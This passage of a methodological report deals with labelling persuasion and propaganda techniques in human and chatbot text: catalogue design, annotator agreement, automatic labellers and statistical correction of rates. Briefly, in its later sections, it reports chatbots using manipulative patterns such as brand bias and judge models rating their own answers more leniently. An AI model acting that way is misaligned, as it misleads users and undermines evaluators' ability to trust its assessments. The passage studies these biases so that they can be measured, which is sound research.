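Co-occurrence also needs a baseline, because common techniques will often appear together by chance. In their audit of everyday chatbot conversations, Poungpeth and colleagues found logical appeal in 68.9 per cent of turns and framing in 34.3 per cent. If the two were independent, they would appear together in about 24 per cent of turns, but the actual overlap could be anywhere from 3 to 34 per cent given these rates alone. The audit also recorded at most three techniques per turn, which can hide co-occurrence. A technique that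 is usually the fourth most noticeable would rarely be recorded with the others, even if it always accompanied them.

The unit of labelling matters too, because two techniques in the same sentence may be in different words. Piskorski and colleagues converted their annotated spans to sentence labels, then published the number of sentences containing each pair of techniques. Based on their totals for single techniques, the average labelled sentence contains about 1.5 techniques in the Bulgarian debates, 1.6 in the Polish ones and 1.1 in the Russian Telegram posts. Politicians may combine techniques more than Telegram users do, or the Russian team may have assigned fewer labels per sentence, since a different team labelled each language.

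### The 2023 confusion matrix

Stefanovitch and Piskorski published a confusion matrix for the 2023 campaign, which shows how often one annotator used one label where another used a different one. Loaded language was the label most often confused with others, and it was confused most with name calling. Doubt and questioning the reputation were also often confused with each other. The researchers attribute the confusion in both pairs to similar definitions.

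They describe labels in this matrix both as "confused" and as co-occurring, and do not explain how they treated passages that an annotator had given two labels. Some of the cases of loaded language and name calling may therefore be more like the 12 spans in the example than the 18.

The matrix contains raw counts, which are high for loaded language and name calling because both labels are common. The disagreement rates in the previous section place these two among the easiest techniques and doubt among the hardest, with questioning the reputation in between at 27 per cent. The rates suggest starting training with doubt, but a project manager who relied on the matrix would start with loaded language and name calling.

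More training might not help with doubt, though, because doubt often forms part of another technique. Stefanovitch and Piskorski also mention that automatic classifiers detected doubt better than most other techniques, which would be surprising if annotators had no shared idea of what it was. Perhaps the annotators recognised doubt but disagreed over whether to label it or the technique it was part of.

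A second matrix, built from the final corpus using the researchers' rough method of matching similar passages across it, gives some support to this explanation. Doubt was confused much less often there than in the original annotations, so discussion seems to have settled many of those cases. Conversation killer, which is by definition a form of loaded language, was confused much more often.

The final labels for loaded language and name calling are probably still inconsistent. After the annotators had settled each article, senior annotators checked whether similar passages in different articles had the same label. They had time to check the attack on reputation family, which includes name calling, and the manipulative wording family, which includes loaded language, only in German and Polish. The boundary between the two techniques is hard to draw even across these two languages. One annotator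 labelled a German adjective meaning "religious-fanatical" as loaded language, and another labelled the Polish for "religious fanatics" as name calling. They may have chosen different labels because one is an adjective and the other a noun, although the guidelines allow name calling to cover both.

### What the remedies cost

Merging two labels is the simplest remedy. If loaded language and name calling became one category called "emotive wording", all 100 spans in the example would have the same label and the disagreement would disappear. But the catalogue would no longer distinguish calling a tax "disgraceful" from calling a person a "parasite". Each annotator gave 112 labels to the 100 spans, because 12 spans had two, and would now give only 100. A model's output would therefore appear to contain 11 per cent fewer techniques with no change in its wording.

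A catalogue with two levels keeps the detailed labels and lets researchers report families when those labels are unreliable. This works for doubt and questioning the reputation, which are both in the attack on reputation family, and for straw man and red herring, which are both distractions. It doesn't help with name calling and loaded language, the most common pair in the matrix. Name calling is an attack on reputation and loaded language is manipulative wording, so the 18 disputed spans would still be disputed at the family level. Whataboutism and appeal to hypocrisy are also in different families.

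Families can also be built from the annotations, as Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026) did in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* for 17 propaganda techniques in tweets about the war in Ukraine. They scored each pair of techniques on two measures. The first was the number of tweets with both labels divided by the number with either, which would be 0.12 for the 100 spans above. The second used a statistical model that estimates each annotator's errors and the probable true labels. They gave the two measures equal weight and grouped the techniques into five families.

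Four annotators then applied these families, plus a "no propaganda" category, and reached an alpha of 0.78, which is very high for this kind of work. But they could see the existing technique labels, so the figure mainly measures agreement on which family a given technique belongs to. It is weak evidence that they would agree on the families in an unlabelled tweet.

Agreement on the families was highest, at 0.74, when the researchers grouped techniques by co-occurrence alone, compared with 0.68 when they ignored co-occurrence. The method itself partly explains this, because when annotators often give two labels to the same tweets, putting both in one family removes any dispute about which matters more. But such a family could easily combine an appeal to fear with the false dilemma used to support it, even though the techniques are quite different.

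A precedence rule determines which label to use when two could apply. In the Slavic list, name calling covers only words that characterise a subject, and a value such as freedom counts as an appeal to values only if it supports an argument. If the writer uses it to describe something, it is loaded language. Such rules change the counts. If annotators had to use name calling alone whenever both labels fit, the 12 shared spans would lose their loaded language label. The number of spans that both annotators recognise as loaded language would then drop from 62 to 50, plus any that the rule added from the disputed 18.

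The best precedence rules refer to something annotators can check. Wei and colleagues needed to separate false information from misrepresentation in their simulated trials, where each case came with a numbered list of evidence. Misrepresentation distorts an item on the list, while false information adds something that isn't there. If a witness saw a man of similar build near a shop, it is misrepresentation to say that the witness identified the defendant inside. In another case, the model acting as prosecutor gave false information by citing surveillance video from a public house, although all the trials took place before 1914. An aggressive inference from accurately stated evidence is neither. Annotators have no comparable way to check whether a statement doubts someone's abilities or attacks their morals.

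Allowing multiple labels is the best solution when one technique serves another or when techniques describe different levels of a text, such as its wording and its arguments. A sentence with an emotive word and a faulty causal argument should get both labels. This makes more work for annotators, who already miss more techniques than they mislabel, as Bassi and colleagues found with memes. Labelling the wording first and the arguments in a second pass might make the task easier.

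When one technique is a type of another, annotators can choose the narrower label, and software can include those cases in totals for the broader one, for example by counting every straw man as a red herring. Near-synonyms are the best candidates for merging, provided the research question doesn't depend on the difference between them.

### A small crosswalk

The same problems arise between catalogues. Stefanovitch and Piskorski observe that earlier lists of persuasion techniques and fallacies overlap very heavily but differ in names and structure. Wei and colleagues also say that the catalogues they consulted largely overlap. Each statement is about lists of a similar kind, with the first covering propaganda and fallacies and the second covering persuasion strategies discussed in AI safety research, so neither implies that a propaganda list can be translated into a list from social psychology.

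The following crosswalk, a table that translates one catalogue's categories into another's, pairs a few techniques from the 23-technique propaganda list with techniques from the 40 listed by Zeng and colleagues, based on the techniques' definitions. It is only an illustration, because nobody has tested these pairs on a shared set of texts.

| 23-technique list | 40-technique list | Problem with the match |
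|---|---|---|
| Appeal to popularity | Social proof | Labellers have used social proof for "millions of people", which need not be a majority |
| Appeal to authority | Expert endorsement; authority endorsement | One category becomes two, with no clear place for a speaker's own standing |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Negative emotion appeal | The second also covers guilt and anger |
| Appeal to values; flag waving | Shared values | Two categories become one, which is mainly about building a connection |
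| Appeal to time | Time pressure | Saying that the time has come does not set a deadline |
| Loaded language | No clear partner | Emotive words could come under framing or either of the emotion appeals |
| No clear partner | Evidence-based persuasion; logical appeal | The propaganda list has no category for sound evidence or reasoning |

Social proof is broader than appeal to popularity, even though the two are the closest match. A sentence that says everybody agrees would normally count as both. But Poungpeth and colleagues' labelling prompt gives, as an example of social proof, a chatbot telling a smoker that millions of people have been in the same position and many have quit. This is probably not an appeal to popularity, which requires "everybody" or a large majority. Relabelling the audit's social proof as appeal to popularity would therefore give too high a count.

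When several categories in one catalogue match a single category in another, their rates can't simply be added. Suppose that a model uses expert endorsement in 20 of 100 turns and authority endorsement in 15, and that both translate to appeal to authority. The translated rate could be anywhere from 20 to 35 per cent, because some turns may contain both. The range can't be narrowed from the two published rates alone, but a researcher who has the labels for each turn can avoid the problem by translating them before counting.

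Translation can also hide differences between models. If one model cites scientists in 30 per cent of turns and newspapers in another 5 per cent, and a second model does the reverse, both will have a 35 per cent rate of appeal to authority after translation. Translating that total back into narrower categories is also a problem. The label "appeal to authority" doesn't show how many of the authorities were experts, so splitting the total in half would be a guess.

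Categories with no counterpart in the other catalogue matter more than imperfect matches. Logical appeal was the most common label in the chatbot audit, and a translation into the propaganda list would delete it. A translation into the 40 techniques would largely remove loaded language, the most common technique in the Slavic corpus. Two studies might then appear to agree on the remaining labels, even though their main findings concern techniques that the translation leaves out.

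Categories may not translate cleanly even when one catalogue is based on another. In adapting the 40-technique list, Wei and colleagues replaced "exploiting weakness" (taking advantage of someone's vulnerabilities or insecurities) with three narrower techniques. One of these is belief coercion, which means dictating what the other party should believe. Their examples of it include a prosecutor's statement that the evidence pushes the probability of guilt above 90 per cent. That statement may be improper, but it doesn't exploit anyone's insecurities, so adding the three new counts together doesn't give the count for the old category.

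Researchers can test a crosswalk by labelling the same texts with both catalogues. For each pair of categories, they can then calculate what share of the texts with each label also have the other. If nearly all appeals to popularity were also labelled social proof, but only a third of social proof was also labelled an appeal to popularity, social proof would contain appeal to popularity. If both shares were high, the two categories could be treated as the same.

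### Two catalogues for wartime tweets

Stähelin and colleagues came close to such a test when they compared two catalogues on English tweets from the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. One was a list of 17 propaganda techniques that Ariana Sahitaj and colleagues published in 2025, which resembles the propaganda lists described earlier. The other was new and organised by what a message is meant to achieve.

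To build the new catalogue, five annotators described the intent of 300 tweets in their own words. GPT-4 grouped the descriptions, and the team revised the groups in discussion and tried them on 500 tweets. The result has 17 detailed labels under five intents:

- Distort reality and rewrite the past.
- Shift blame and justify aggression.
- Delegitimise the opponent.
- Manufacture consent and identity.
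- Confuse and distract.

Annotators agreed much more on the technique catalogue (kappa 0.594) than on the intent catalogue (0.309). Stähelin and colleagues argue that the lower figure comes from real ambiguity, since a tweet can have several plausible intents, and not from unclear guidelines. They also think the intent catalogue captures more, because it shows why someone wrote a message as well as how, and groups strategies that technique lists scatter over many labels or omit.

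One of their examples supports the point about ambiguity. A sarcastic tweet suggests that some people excuse Nazis as long as they kill Russians and not Jews. Of seven annotators, three thought its main purpose was to delegitimise the opponent, two chose distorting reality and two chose shifting blame. Only five of the 21 pairs of annotators agree, yet all three readings make sense and the tweet may well do all three things. The kappa values are for the main label of each tweet, so some of the measured disagreement probably arises because tweets fit several categories and annotators had to choose one as the main label.

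The catalogue itself must cause some of the remaining disagreement. It has two labels for guilt by association, one mostly for Nazi analogies and one for blaming a whole group for its links to a few members. A tweet that calls the entire Ukrainian army Nazis because of one regiment could get either label. Five of the 17 labels also belong to more than one intent. For example, conspiracy narratives can come under manufacturing consent or under confusing and distracting, so two annotators who agree on the detailed label can still disagree about the intent.

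The gap between the two kappas also doesn't isolate the difference between the catalogues. The propaganda tweets differed between the test sets because the researchers chose them to balance the labels of each catalogue, so some of the gap could come from one set containing harder tweets. Sahitaj and colleagues' method also has a language model suggest labels for people to check, which had raised agreement in their own study. If the annotators behind the 0.594 saw such suggestions, they had a common starting point.

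Stähelin and colleagues argue that the intent catalogue captures more, but they do not show that its labels reveal anything the technique labels miss, and they acknowledge that its advantages still need testing beyond their data. A direct test would apply both catalogues to the same tweets and check whether annotators can reliably distinguish different intents among tweets that use identical techniques. Chatbot output poses a further difficulty because the chatbot may have no intent to identify.

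They also trained language models to assign the broad categories of each catalogue, and report consistently better results for the technique catalogue. The score that gives every category equal weight was higher for that catalogue in 15 of 16 set-ups, but the score that weights categories by frequency was higher in only ten. The best frequency-weighted score was 0.685, for the intent catalogue, compared with a best of 0.661 for the technique catalogue. Low agreement between annotators therefore didn't prevent a model from learning the common intents, although it did worse on the rare ones.

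### Choosing a catalogue

A team should first check whether a catalogue makes the distinctions its research question needs. It can do this by writing down the claim it hopes to publish. To claim that a model insults people more often after training, the team needs a separate label for name calling, even if annotators often confuse it with loaded language. It doesn't need that label to claim that the model uses more emotive wording after training. To claim that the model persuades mainly with evidence, it can't use the propaganda lists, even if their annotators agree perfectly.

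Coverage is the share of persuasion attempts that fit one of the catalogue's named categories. The small share of "other" labels in the 2023 campaign suggests good coverage of news articles. But annotators had instructions to leave a passage unmarked if they doubted that it contained a technique, so some attempts that fitted no category may have gone unlabelled. Reading a sample of unlabelled passages would give a better estimate. High coverage can also be a bad sign, because a few vague categories can cover almost anything.

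Annotator agreement matters most for the labels that the research question depends on. A fair comparison of catalogues requires the same texts, the same type of annotators and the same number of labels per text. The two kappas for wartime tweets were not calculated on the same texts, so comparing them is not a fair test of the catalogues.

If annotators often disagree about which of two labels applies, the difference between the labels' rates means little. Two clear labels can still be redundant if they nearly always appear together. How distinct two labels are depends on the texts. For example, flag waving and appeal to values might be hard to separate in speeches about national defence but easy in conversations about buying a laptop.

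These criteria can conflict. For example, the intent catalogue's distinction may be more useful, but annotators agree on it less. When a team is unsure, it is safer to use the finer labels and record every annotator's choices, because the team can merge two categories later in seconds but would have to label the texts again to split one.

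## Labelling at scale with classifiers and language models

Labelling persuasion techniques by hand is slow. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025), three people took an average of 152 seconds per tweet to choose the main propaganda technique. At that pace, one person would need about 320 hours to label the 7,657 chatbot turns in the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues. Most large studies of language model output therefore use an automatic labeller. A labeller that makes more mistakes on one model's text than on another's can produce a false difference between the models.

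### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. It scores each unit of text, such as a sentence, for each technique, and the researcher chooses how high a score must be to count as a label. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* describes a tool that gives journalists a confidence score for each technique in each sentence and a slider for setting the threshold. Lowering the threshold reveals more techniques but also produces more false alarms, so the rate of a technique measured by a classifier depends partly on the threshold.

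A prompted language model takes written instructions along with the text and returns its labels in words. A zero-shot prompt gives it only definitions, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples. Sahitaj and colleagues used a few-shot prompt with Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. For each tweet, the model extracted the suspicious spans, explained why they were propagandistic, and named a technique for each span and then one for the whole tweet. Researchers can switch a prompted model to a new catalogue by rewriting the prompt, whereas a classifier needs new training data.

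Prompted models can give different labels when irrelevant details of the prompt change. When Sahitaj and colleagues ran the same prompt five times, the results were stable. When they shuffled the order of the definitions and examples for every tweet, all five runs gave the same overall label for 94 per cent of tweets, but the same span labels in only 81 per cent of cases. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the labels are correct, because a model can make the same mistake each time.

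Researchers can also combine the two kinds by having a large language model label thousands of texts, then training a small model that is cheap to run to imitate it. Sahitaj and colleagues trained four small models this way. The best reached an F1 score of 0.67 for finding roughly the same spans as the large model, but only 0.40 when the technique had to match as well. Both scores measure how well the small model copies the large one, including its errors.

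### Checking a labeller against people

Researchers can find out how far to trust an automatic labeller by comparing it with human labels:

1. Draw a random sample from every source in the comparison, which means each model, each prompt and any human writers.
2. Have at least two people label the samples without seeing the automatic labels, then settle their disagreements.
3. Use part of each sample to choose the labelling model, the prompt or the threshold.
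4. Run the chosen labeller on the rest, known as the held-out sample.
5. Compare the two sets of labels separately for each technique and each source.

Suppose that people find social proof in 40 of 200 held-out turns from one chatbot. The labeller marks 48 turns, including 32 of those 40. Its recall, also called sensitivity, is 32/40 = 0.80. Its precision, the share of its labels that are right, is 32/48 = 0.67. Of the 160 turns without social proof, it leaves 144 unmarked, so its specificity is 0.90. F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.73, and kappa between the labeller and the final human labels is 0.65.

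Precision depends on how common the technique is. If only 4 of the 200 turns contained social proof, a labeller with the same sensitivity and specificity would find about three of them and wrongly flag about 20 others, so its precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.14. A precision measured on chatbot replies therefore doesn't apply to forum comments, for example, if the technique is rarer there.

Measuring recall for rare techniques also requires large samples. Researchers need roughly 60 texts that contain a technique to measure recall to within about 10 percentage points either way. If the technique appears in 2 per cent of turns, they must read about 3,000 random turns to find that many. They can save time by reading extra turns that the labeller marked, as long as they weight the results to match the original proportions. But they still have to read many unmarked turns, because those contain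 any instances the labeller missed.

### Results on news and parliamentary debates

The classifier in the journalists' tool uses the 23-technique list. Across nine languages, six of which were in its training data, its F1 was 41.8 per cent micro-averaged and 23.7 per cent macro-averaged. The lower macro average suggests that it did worse on rare techniques than on common ones. If precision and recall were equal, the micro-averaged score would mean that nearly six in ten of the classifier's labels were wrong and that it missed nearly six in ten of the labels human annotators had assigned.

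Piskorski and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language in their Slavic corpus to label sentences with techniques from the 25-technique list. The table shows some of the F1 scores for individual techniques, with the number of test sentences containing each technique in brackets.

| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name calling or labelling | 0.68 (38) | 0.27 (11) | 0.27 (22) |
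| Casting doubt | 0.53 (62) | 0.22 (26) | 0.15 (20) |
| Loaded language | 0.42 (37) | 0.59 (44) | 0.17 (63) |
| Appeal to values | 0 (8) | 0.61 (19) | 0.27 (18) |
| Straw man | 0.29 (10) | 0 (6) | 0 (10) |
| Guilt by association | 0 (2) | 0 (4) | 0 (4) |

The scores mostly follow the amount of training data. The Polish classifier had 176 training sentences with an appeal to values and the Bulgarian one had 41. For name calling, the Bulgarian classifier had 233 and the Polish one 66. A study that applied these classifiers to both parliaments would find that Bulgarian politicians never appeal to values, simply because the Bulgarian classifier can't recognise it. (The zeros for guilt by association say little, since they rest on two to four sentences.)

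Some techniques have recognisable vocabulary. Piskorski and colleagues also trained a much simpler classifier that uses only sequences of three to five characters, and gave it spans known to contain a technique, without context. Its F1 for loaded language was 0.60 in Bulgarian and 0.68 in Polish, but for straw man it was 0.06 in Bulgarian and 0 in Polish.

They tested prompted language models on an easier task, assigning sentences to the six families instead of the 25 techniques. Five models with zero-shot prompts had micro-averaged F1 scores between 0.25 and 0.40. When the models answered a separate yes-or-no question for each family, they scored 0.26 to 0.56 for attack on reputation and 0.33 to 0.50 for manipulative wording, but only 0.08 to 0.28 for distraction. Distraction is especially hard to judge from a single sentence, because a labeller has to know the original topic to see that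 the speaker has changed it. The five models, which included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores don't indicate what current models can do.

A good automatic labeller may still score poorly if the human labels are inconsistent. In the earlier worked example, the two annotators each found technique A in 30 turns and agreed on 20 of them, so one would score an F1 of 0.67 against the other. For technique B, each found three turns and they agreed on one, giving an F1 of 0.33. An automatic labeller with an F1 of 0.33 for technique B would therefore match a second annotator. Reports of labeller performance are easier to interpret when they include one annotator's score against another on the same texts.

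### Open and subtle persuasion

The texts in those tests were written by people. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) examines how detection changes when a language model writes the text. Its dataset, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 generated texts in six languages. The researchers started with human texts labelled as persuasive, taken from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Four language models then produced new versions in four ways: paraphrasing the text, rewriting it to make the persuasion subtler, rewriting it to make the persuasion stronger, or writing a new persuasive text from a neutral one-sentence summary.

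The same four models also acted as detectors, answering yes or no to whether a text contained persuasion. The results therefore do not show how well they recognise particular techniques. In English, F1 was almost the same for paraphrased texts as for the human originals. It was on average 5 per cent higher for intensified texts and almost 10 per cent higher for open-ended texts, but 20 per cent lower for subtly rewritten texts. The pattern was the same in the other five languages.

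The fall of 20 per cent understates how much subtle persuasion the detectors missed. Every test used the same 500 non-persuasive human texts, so the number of false alarms stayed constant and only recall could change F1. For English news, each detector also had nearly the same score on open-ended texts whichever model wrote them, which suggests that it caught nearly all of them. The next table shows the percentage of texts that each detector called persuasive, calculated from the published F1 scores on that assumption.

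| Detector | Non-persuasive human texts | Persuasive human texts | Subtle, by GPT-4.1 Mini | Subtle, by Llama 3.3 70B | Subtle, by Gemma 3 27B | Subtle, by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23 | 72 | 29 | 35 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 77 | 37 | 41 | 33 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 | 81 | 60 | 68 | 61 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 | 89 | 69 | 74 | 66 | 75 |

GPT-4.1 Mini detected 72 per cent of the human-written persuasive texts but only about 31 per cent of the subtle rewrites, which is only slightly above the 23 per cent of non-persuasive texts it wrongly flagged. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected more of the subtle texts, mainly because it flagged more texts of every kind. The instructions probably contributed to the missed cases, since they told the detectors to be very conservative and to answer no when unsure.

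If the rewriting had removed the persuasion, "no" would have been the right answer. But when Modzelewski and colleagues had two annotators check 400 of the generated texts, nearly 98 per cent met the criteria for persuasion. The annotators could see what each text was supposed to do, though, which may have made them more likely to find persuasion.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 of 0.667 on the human texts from ChangeMyView. If half of the texts are persuasive, a detector that labels every text persuasive gets the same F1, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. By the same calculation as before, Gemini labelled as persuasive 489 of the 500 persuasive texts and 477 of the 500 supposedly non-persuasive ones. People post on ChangeMyView to change someone's mind, so many of those 477 may well have contained an attempt at persuasion. If so, the F1 understates how well Gemini detects such attempts.

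The main lesson for studies of technique use is that a labeller's recall depends on writing style. Subtle rewrites used "might" more often than the human originals, and intensified rewrites used more comparative and superlative adverbs. If one chatbot hedges and another is blunt, a labeller may find fewer techniques in the hedging chatbot's text even if both use them equally.

### Simulated debates and suggested labels

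One way researchers have tried to get better labels is to split the decision into two steps. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) has a language model choose first among seven broad categories, then among the techniques in the chosen category, with 20 techniques in total. The second choice is easier because there are fewer options, but a wrong first choice rules out the right technique.

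Another approach is to generate text whose techniques are known in advance. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, had language models debate 146 controversial topics. They told each debater to use or avoid one of four strategies (causal, empirical, emotional or moral argument). Another model checked whether each argument followed the debater's instructions and could send it back for revision. The debates produced 11,420 arguments.

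Five copies of GPT-4o then rated every argument from 1 to 5 for each strategy. Each copy had a persona with a different age, sex, race, education and party affiliation, chosen to resemble the adult population of the United States. Ji and colleagues averaged the five ratings and trained a small classifier to predict the averages.

They also recruited 355 people to rate a sample of the arguments on the same scale. Agreement between individual raters was low, with an average kappa of 0.148 on the five-point scale and 0.321 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The averaged GPT-4o ratings had rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 with the averaged human ratings (1 would mean both put the arguments in the same order). A single GPT-4o rater was closer to the human consensus than a single person was (0.51 compared with 0.33).

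That comparison supports using a model instead of one briefly trained online worker, but it doesn't show that the model is as good as a group of people or an expert. The five personas also use the same model, so averaging their ratings smooths out differences between them but doesn't correct any misunderstanding they all share.

The small classifier correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with the GPT-4o ratings, but at only 0.61 to 0.73 with human ratings of the same kind of argument. If a paper reported only the higher figures, readers would learn only how well one model imitates another. The classifier was weaker still outside debates. In presidential debates, its average causal score (from 0 to 1) was 0.41 higher for arguments that people had labelled as slippery slopes than for the rest. In Wang and colleagues' charity conversations, the difference between sentences with and without a logical appeal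 was only 0.05.

Sahitaj and colleagues had people choose the final labels with suggestions from a language model. In the first round, three annotators chose one technique for each tweet without help. In the second, they could see the spans that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted and the technique it had named for each one. Agreement on the techniques (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.12 to 0.59, and the average time per tweet fell from 152 to 41 seconds. At those speeds, three people labelling 1,000 tweets would need about 34 hours in total instead of 126.

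The higher agreement could mean the labels were better. Annotators overlook more techniques than they misname, as Bassi and colleagues found with memes, and highlighted spans make a technique harder to overlook. But three people who follow the same suggestions will agree with each other even if the suggestions are wrong.

Several details point towards the second explanation. The annotators could not see the model's label for the whole tweet, yet their majority choice matched it with a kappa of 0.84. This figure is somewhat inflated because a model prediction replaced the human label in the tweets where no two annotators agreed, about a tenth of the total. The hidden label was also easy to guess, since in tweets with at least three extracted spans it matched the visible label on the first span 77 per cent of the time.

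The two rounds also differed in other ways. The first used a random sample of tweets, while the second used tweets chosen to balance the techniques the model had predicted. In the second round, a new annotator replaced the most experienced one, and the other two had already practised. Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the time saved, and warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

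The study therefore shows that suggestions make annotators faster and more consistent, but not that suggestions make them more accurate. A better test would have the same annotators label a random half of the tweets with suggestions and the other half without, then compare both sets of labels with an expert's. Researchers could also plant some wrong suggestions and count how many the annotators accept. Suggestions also can't help with techniques that the model misses. It found no span in 94 of 4,534 propagandistic tweets, and 30 of those contained fairly clear propaganda.

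### Correcting the rates

A labeller's errors distort the measured rates of techniques in a predictable way. If 343 of 1,000 turns contain framing, a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 will find about 274 of them and wrongly mark about 66 of the other 657. It will report 340 turns, or 34 per cent, which is close to the true rate of 34.3 per cent because the missed cases and the false alarms nearly cancel out.

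They don't cancel out at other rates. In general:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for studies in which a language model grades answers as right or wrong. It works equally well when the model labels a technique as present or absent. The next table applies it to two chatbots, with observed rates of 34 and 26 per cent.

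| | First chatbot | Second chatbot | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 34.0% | 26.0% | 8.0 |
| Corrected, with specificity 0.90 for both | 34.3% | 22.9% | 11.4 |
| Corrected, with specificity 0.95 for the second | 34.3% | 28.0% | 6.3 |

If the labeller is equally accurate on both chatbots, the raw figures understate the gap. But if it raises half as many false alarms on the second chatbot's text, the gap shrinks to 6.3 points. The observed rates are the same in both cases, so we can only tell which correction is right by having people label text from each chatbot.

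With this labeller, raw rates are too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. The distortion is worst for rare techniques. A technique that a chatbot uses in 2 per cent of turns would be labelled in 11.4 per cent, and one that it never uses would be labelled in 10 per cent. Most techniques in a long catalogue are rare, so a raw technique profile can consist largely of false alarms. A labeller needs very high specificity to measure rare techniques.

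The correction is also uncertain, because sensitivity and specificity are estimated from samples. If people have labelled 100 turns that use the technique and 100 that don't for each chatbot, the gap of 6.3 points has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, even with an unlimited number of automatically labelled turns.

Using one human-labelled sample for all models would save work. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid for new texts if the labeller's errors depend only on whether the right answer is yes or no. That assumption is risky for persuasion, given how much recall fell when the wording became subtler.

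*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can make a comparison between models much less accurate. In its example, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered exam questions in multiple subjects, and Mistral Large graded the answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades showed it 12.7 points behind. After the shared correction, it was 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where random guessing would give 1.

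Correcting the two models separately removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The formula is of little use with a poor labeller because it then divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference between models together with the labeller's sensitivity and specificity for each, and weakening the claim when those figures are poor.

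An alternative method starts from the human labels and adjusts the rate they give. Suppose people find a technique in 27 per cent of a random sample of a chatbot's turns, while the labeller finds it in 30 per cent of the same sample and 34 per cent of all turns. The full set seems to contain more of the technique than the sample, so the estimate should go up. The method adds a fraction of the 4-point difference, and the fraction depends on how good the labeller is. With a fraction of 0.65, the estimate would be 29.6 per cent. If the labeller is useless, the fraction falls to about zero and the estimate is the human rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares methods of this kind with the older formula and, according to Fiedler, finds them more efficient. In Fiedler's biology example, the alternative method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points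 instead of 4.8.

No correction can fix errors in the human labels. The "true rate" in the formula is the rate that the human annotators would have found, so it leaves out any techniques they would have overlooked.

### When a model labels its own text

Chatbot studies sometimes have a model label its own output. Poungpeth and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label replies from five models, including itself. If a model is less likely to label its own text as manipulative, it could appear less manipulative than the other models.

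The best evidence of such leniency comes from models that grade answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that every model ranked its own answers higher than outside models ranked them. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias. Models also favoured answers from their own family by about the same amount, but that calculation included each model's own answers, so it doesn't show whether they favour other models in the family.

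*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to technique labelling, because the models checked answers against separate rubric items. They still favoured their own answers. The bias was clearly stronger for answers that a model recognised as its own, particularly on a programming test. It also grew with answer length on the programming test and a health test.

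The effect of self-preference on technique labels is less obvious. Deciding whether a reply contains framing is descriptive, and neither answer makes the reply look better. Deciding whether it contains false information or a threat is closer to grading, so a model seems more likely to under-report these in its own replies. A model might also miss a technique in its own text because the wording is typical of its output.

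Persuaficial allows a rough test of whether models miss persuasion in their own writing, since the same four models wrote the subtle texts and tried to detect the persuasion in them. GPT-4.1 Mini found persuasion in 29 per cent of its own texts, about 2 points below its average for all four writers. The other detectors were also 1.5 to 3.5 points below their averages on GPT-4.1 Mini's texts, so those texts seem to have been slightly harder for every detector. None of the four models was clearly more likely to miss persuasion in its own texts, and Gemma 3 found slightly more in its own than the other detectors' results would suggest. These results are reassuring for detecting persuasion in English news texts, but the models are old and the test doesn't cover individual techniques.

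Using labellers from several developers makes a bias easier to notice. *DarkBench* (2025), a test for six manipulative patterns in chatbot replies, used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to label the output of 14 models. One of the patterns is brand bias, in which a chatbot makes its own company's products look better, and a labeller from the same company is an especially awkward choice for detecting it. If the only labeller that finds no brand bias in a chatbot comes from that chatbot's developer, researchers have a reason to look more closely. All three labellers can still share a bias, so *DarkBench* also had three people label 1,680 examples from across the 14 models as a check.

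## Comparing technique use across models and with human writers

Once a team knows how accurate its labeller is, it can compare the technique profiles of different writers. But a profile depends on the request as well as the writer. A chatbot's answers to questions about depression will have a quite different profile from its explanations of gluten intolerance.

### Setting up the comparison

A fair comparison of several models involves six steps:

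1. Write prompts that cover the topics of interest. Give every model the same prompts, the same background instructions and, if the models have to argue, the same positions to defend.
2. Collect several replies to each prompt from each model, because models choose their words partly at random. Record refusals as well.
3. Mix the texts together and have one labeller label them all without knowing who wrote which. Check its labels against human ones on a sample from every source.
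4. Report how often each technique occurs, both per turn and per 1,000 words.
5. Calculate the uncertainty of each rate from the variation between prompts, not between turns.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.

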